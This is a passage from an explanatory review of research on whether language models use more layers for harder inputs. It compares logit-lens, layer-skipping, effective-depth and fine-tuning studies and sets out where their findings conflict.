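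The choice of lens could reverse the sign of the correlation. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The model also performed close to chance on several tasks. It scored 53% on one task with two possible answers, so for many of those examples the depth shows the layer at which a guess stopped changing.

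Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied ordinary text instead. They gave four open models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's final choice ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, this was about layer 5 on average for words such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The order was the same when they used the last time a word rose to the top rank, a measure closer to prediction depth.

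This resembles the contrast between typical and unusual images, but much of it may come from how common the words are. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the final layer. About 80% of these early predictions differed from the final ones. A layer that always predicted "the", whatever the passage, would still match the output whenever the output was "the". Such a prediction, like the one for the typical clock, settles before the network has done much with the input.

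Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens caused the bias towards common tokens. They trained new versions of the lens in which the most frequent token had a thousandth of its usual influence, and it still dominated the early layers. The lens is therefore less likely to be the cause, but the test does not separate the effect of common words from that of easy contexts. Comparing common and rare words that have the same probability in the model's final prediction would help.

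Their results on names separate the two better. When a model completes "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New York City", it has to choose the first token from many possible places, but "City" is easy to predict after "New York". For correct three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B's first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. This isn't a perfect control, because the tokens in the three positions are still different words. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison from a single answer, in which the number 13 settled in late layers when the model first produced it and in earlier layers when the model repeated it.

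Gupta and colleagues also found that models answer a multiple-choice question in two stages. The models moved the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) to the top ranks in roughly the first half of their layers and chose among them in the second half. To test this without the lens, the researchers copied the embedding from a run on a sentiment task into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they copied it in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in a late one. This is good evidence for the two stages, but it doesn't show that the second stage takes more layers on harder questions.

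### Late-settling words and correct answers

Chen and colleagues used depth to judge long written solutions to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They compared the logit lens's probabilities at each layer with the final ones, using a distance that is 0 when the two are identical. They counted a token as settled at the first layer where this distance was at most 0.5, and as "deep-thinking" if that layer was in roughly the last 15% of the network (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model).

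Unlike prediction depth, their rule uses the first layer that comes close to the output, even if a later layer moves away again. For example, if the distances at layers 1 to 5 were 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the threshold were 0.5, the token would settle at layer 2 by their rule, but the distance would stay below the threshold only from layer 4.

They collected 25 answers per question from eight versions of open reasoning models, sorted the answers into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens, and correlated that share with accuracy. The average correlation was 0.69, and 30 of the 32 combinations of model and test were positive. Each correlation comes from only five points, so the individual values, which range from −0.66 to 0.98, are unreliable, but their direction is fairly consistent. Answer length had an average correlation of −0.59 with accuracy.

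This is compatible with the image result, even though image predictions that settled late were wrong more often, because Chen and colleagues scored whole answers rather than single predictions, and a good solution can contain many difficult steps. The mix of words may also explain some of the correlation. In the example they show, words like "and" and "is" often settled early, while the symbols after "+" and "=" settled late. A rambling answer with more connecting words would have a lower share of deep-thinking tokens, even if the model did the same work on each calculation.

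### Stopping at an early layer

If easy words settle early, a model could stop there and save the remaining layers. Early-exit networks do this with a rule that does not need the final answer. A classifier at each exit gives probabilities $p_l(c)$, and the network stops at the first exit where the largest one passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$E(x) = \min\{\, l : \max_c p_l(c) \ge \tau \,\}.$$

If the threshold is 0.9 and the confidences at the first three exits are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.93, the network stops at the third exit. With a lower threshold, the network skips more layers but gives more wrong answers.

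CALM and DeeBERT are early-exit methods for language models. Belrose and colleagues point out that such methods change how the model trains, so they cannot show how an ordinary model behaves. The training typically rewards the early classifiers for correct answers, which pushes the early layers to make answers readable. If easy inputs then exit first, this shows that a network can learn to finish them early. An ordinary model is not trained to finish early, so if its predictions on easy inputs still settle early, this is a property of the model rather than of the exit rule.

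How much computation early exit can save depends on how many predictions settle early and at which layer. If 60% of tokens could stop at layer 16 of 32 and the rest needed every layer, the model would run 22.4 layers on average and save 30%. If every token settled in the last quarter of the network, even perfect stopping would save at most 25%. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters and found that tokens settled late in most of them. This suggests that early exit would save little computation in most such models unless they were trained for it.

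Checking whether to stop also takes computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output matrix has about 525 million entries (128,256 × 4,096), while each of the 32 layers has roughly 217 million weights. Applying the full logit lens once takes about as many multiplications as running two more layers, ignoring the computation attention needs over long texts. A practical system needs a test that takes less computation, or only a few layers where it can stop.

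Stopping early creates another problem for language models that image classifiers don't have. Each layer can use that layer's embeddings of earlier tokens, so if the model stops early on one token, later tokens may lack embeddings they need. Whether that matters depends on what the late layers contribute, which researchers can test by skipping them.

### What changes when a layer is skipped

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly while it processed ten school mathematics problems. They then measured how much the contributions of the later layers changed:

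$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert},$$

where the bars mark the run with the skipped layer. A value near 0 means that layer $l$ does the same thing with or without the skipped layer, and so hardly builds on it.

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of the model, the computation in later layers changed considerably. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, though the late layers did matter for the token the model was about to produce. When they skipped late layers only for earlier tokens, the computation on later tokens hardly changed, apart from a few layers near the top. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. The small effect on later tokens suggests that stopping early on one token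 would do little damage to the tokens after it.

To find out whether harder problems shift the work to later layers, they calculated a depth score. If $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens, the score is the average layer number, weighted by effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

In a three-layer model whose layers have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is about 1.7. If the effects on a harder problem were 1, 2 and 3, the score would be about 2.3. Csordás and colleagues compared scores across difficulty levels in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and across numbers of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining several facts together. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with difficulty in either dataset.

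They got a similar result by erasing information. They replaced one token's embedding at one layer with an average embedding and measured how much the answer changed. In one arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model solved the steps in order through its layers, the numbers used in the last step should have mattered until a later layer than those used in the first, but they didn't.

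The depth score can miss some changes, though. If an easy problem uses only layer 2 of a three-layer model and a hard one uses all three layers equally, both score 2. The score would therefore look unchanged if a model started earlier and finished later on hard problems. It also counts only effects on later tokens, which the second half of the model hardly influences, so it would miss extra late computation on the current token.

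Csordás and colleagues also mention earlier studies that complicate their conclusion. In those studies, removing or rearranging layers did little harm to most tasks but more to mathematics. This could mean that mathematics needs more layers, or that small mistakes do more damage there. If each token still had a 99% chance of being right after layers were removed, a 200-token solution would be entirely correct only about 13% of the time.

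Csordás and colleagues also trained small models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics problems. In the few examples they tested, later steps of the calculation used more layers, especially in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly produced no such change. Llama's lack of adaptation may therefore come from how it was trained, since a standard network can learn to use more layers for later steps.

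### Similar effective depth on three tests

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to 12 models from the Qwen-2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three tests of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AIME24 (a competition for strong high-school students). Effective depth means the number of layers that contribute materially to the output, and they estimated it in three ways:

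- The first uses the angle between what a layer adds and the running total. A negative cosine means the layer partly erases what is there, and a positive one means it strengthens it. Effective depth is where the average turns from negative to positive.
- The second is the layer where the distance between the logit lens's probabilities and the final ones falls below half its maximum.
- The third is the first layer where the five top tokens from the logit lens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

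Averaging their published ratios over the models gives these shares of the network:

| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from erasing to strengthening | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Distance from final probabilities | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Overlap of top five tokens | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The second row leaves out the smallest reasoning model, whose effective depth was 1 on GSM8K but 20 and 24 on the other two tests. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, and this gap seems to be an example of that instability.

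The results differ less between tests than between measures. A 32-billion-parameter model uses about 70% of its layers by the first measure and about 95% by the third, so no single number gives its effective depth. The first row shows a slight rise from HellaSwag to the mathematics tests. In the three 14-billion-parameter models, the change came at layer 26 or 27 on HellaSwag and between layers 30 and 32 on mathematics. But these tests differ in kind as well as difficulty, and the average was the same for the two mathematics tests, where difficulty is easier to compare.

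Developers had trained four of the 12 models to write out long chains of reasoning. These four solve harder problems than the models they came from, but Hu, Zhou and Zhang found no increase in their effective depth and attribute the improvement to longer reasoning. A model runs its layers again for every token it writes, so a 2,000-token solution takes about ten times as many passes through the network as a 200-token one. A language model can therefore use more computation on a hard problem without using more layers per token.

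### Family relationships with more steps

Averages over whole answers can hide a change in a few important tokens. If one token in 20 needs ten more layers on a hard problem, the average rises by only half a layer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this with a task whose answer is a single token. In an easy story, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister called Elizabeth, so the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Harder stories chain up to ten relationships and contain no irrelevant facts. There were 100 stories for each chain length.

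Curth and colleagues tested models from several families, with about 120 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the logit lens rather than the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close an embedding already was to giving the answer, not what it might become after more processing. In every model, the lens gave family words a high probability from about two thirds of the way through the network.

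In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on easy stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such gap. Accuracy on long stories also peaked much lower, so part of the delay could come from the models rarely solving those stories at all. In one 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ten-step stories reached 50% in the middle layers but fell back to 10% at the output. Curth and colleagues suspect that this model needed a different prompt format.

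They also traced when the model uses each relationship. They changed one word in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed from "brother" to "uncle". Then they copied a single embedding from the original run into the altered one and measured how much of the original answer came back:

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}\right\},$$

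where $D$ is the score of the original answer minus that of the new one. If "brother" leads by 4 points in the original run, trails by 2 in the altered run and leads by 1 after copying, the recovery is 3/6, or a half. When copying the embedding of the changed word no longer restores the answer, the information has moved on to other tokens. When copying the embedding of the last word does restore it, the information has arrived there.

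In longer stories, pretrained models generally moved the information out of the changed word at an earlier layer. The information also tended to reach the last word earlier, except in stories with more varied relationships. So the models seem to start combining information sooner on harder stories, rather than continue for longer. But stories with more steps are also longer, and Curth and colleagues did not compare them with equally long stories that need fewer steps, so the models might use the extra layers to process the additional text.

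### How fine-tuning changes the result

The clearest adaptation appeared after training on the task. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights, while LoRA kept the original weights and learned a small correction to those used for attention, the step that moves information between tokens.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
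|---|---|---|
| Answer readable later for harder stories | Little evidence | Yes, mainly in larger models |
| More layers used to combine information in harder stories | Yes | Yes, and more layers overall |
| Accuracy on stories longer than those in training | Kept | Fell |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |

The two rows on depth show different results for the same LoRA models. The models hardly adapt to difficulty when measured with the logit lens, but they do in the copying experiment, where they begin combining information earlier and finish later on longer stories.

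Curth and colleagues suggest that a model must keep some layers for general language processing, which limits how many it can use for a hard problem. In their view, full fine-tuning removes this limit by giving up the model's other abilities. They also suggest that fully fine-tuned models fail on longer stories because they already use their full depth on the stories they trained on. Both explanations fit the results, but neither is certain, because the two methods differ in how many weights they change as well as in which layers they free up.

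### Which findings conflict

The studies use "hard" and "deep" in several senses, and most of the disagreement comes from that.

| Study | What is hard | What counts as depth | More depth when harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | An example learned late | Last change of the top answer | Yes, loosely |
| Gupta and colleagues | A less predictable word | When the final word reaches the top | Yes |
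| Csordás and colleagues | A harder problem or more steps | Which layers matter when skipped | No |
| Hu, Zhou and Zhang | A harder test | Where layers start refining the output | Hardly |
| Curth and colleagues, before fine-tuning | More steps | When the answer is readable, and when information moves | Sometimes |

The results on words are consistent with those on problems. A solution to a competition problem contains many words like "the" and "is", and a simple story contains unexpected names. Words within each text can therefore settle at very different layers even if the two texts have the same average.

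A prediction that is readable at an early layer can also still need the late layers. For example, a model's top word might settle at layer 5 with a probability of 0.4, which later layers raise to 0.9. Skipping those layers would leave the top word the same but change the output probabilities. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers make this kind of adjustment, so their results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues.

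None of these studies tested whether the image result holds for mislabelled training examples. In the nearest experiment, Belrose and colleagues gave three models a prompt containing a few examples with wrong answers, followed by a new one to solve. Accuracy was highest at an early layer and fell to chance by the output. As with the ship labelled "frog", the early layers gave the better answer and the later ones matched the wrong labels. But the cause may be different, because the wrong labels were in the prompt and not stored in the models' weights. For labels learned in training, the best evidence on text is still from Dankers and Titov, whose classifiers moved mislabelled examples towards the wrong class gradually over many layers.

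The evidence conflicts on chains of reasoning in pretrained models. Csordás and colleagues report no evidence that such models adapt their depth to the problem, while Curth and colleagues found some. Curth and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier work's loose definition of difficulty and its averaging over many tokens. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between HellaSwag and AIME24. It applies less well to MQuAKE, where the number of steps is known, although the averaging remains. The depth score could also explain the difference, since it can stay the same when a model spreads its work over more layers, both earlier and later.

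The two groups also tested mostly different models. A direct comparison would calculate the depth score for the family stories in Llama 3.1 8B, repeat the copying experiment in the 70-billion-parameter version, and include padded stories to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of text length. If the depth score stayed flat on stories where the copying experiment found earlier mixing, the conflict would come from the measures. If the larger model showed no earlier mixing, the models would differ.
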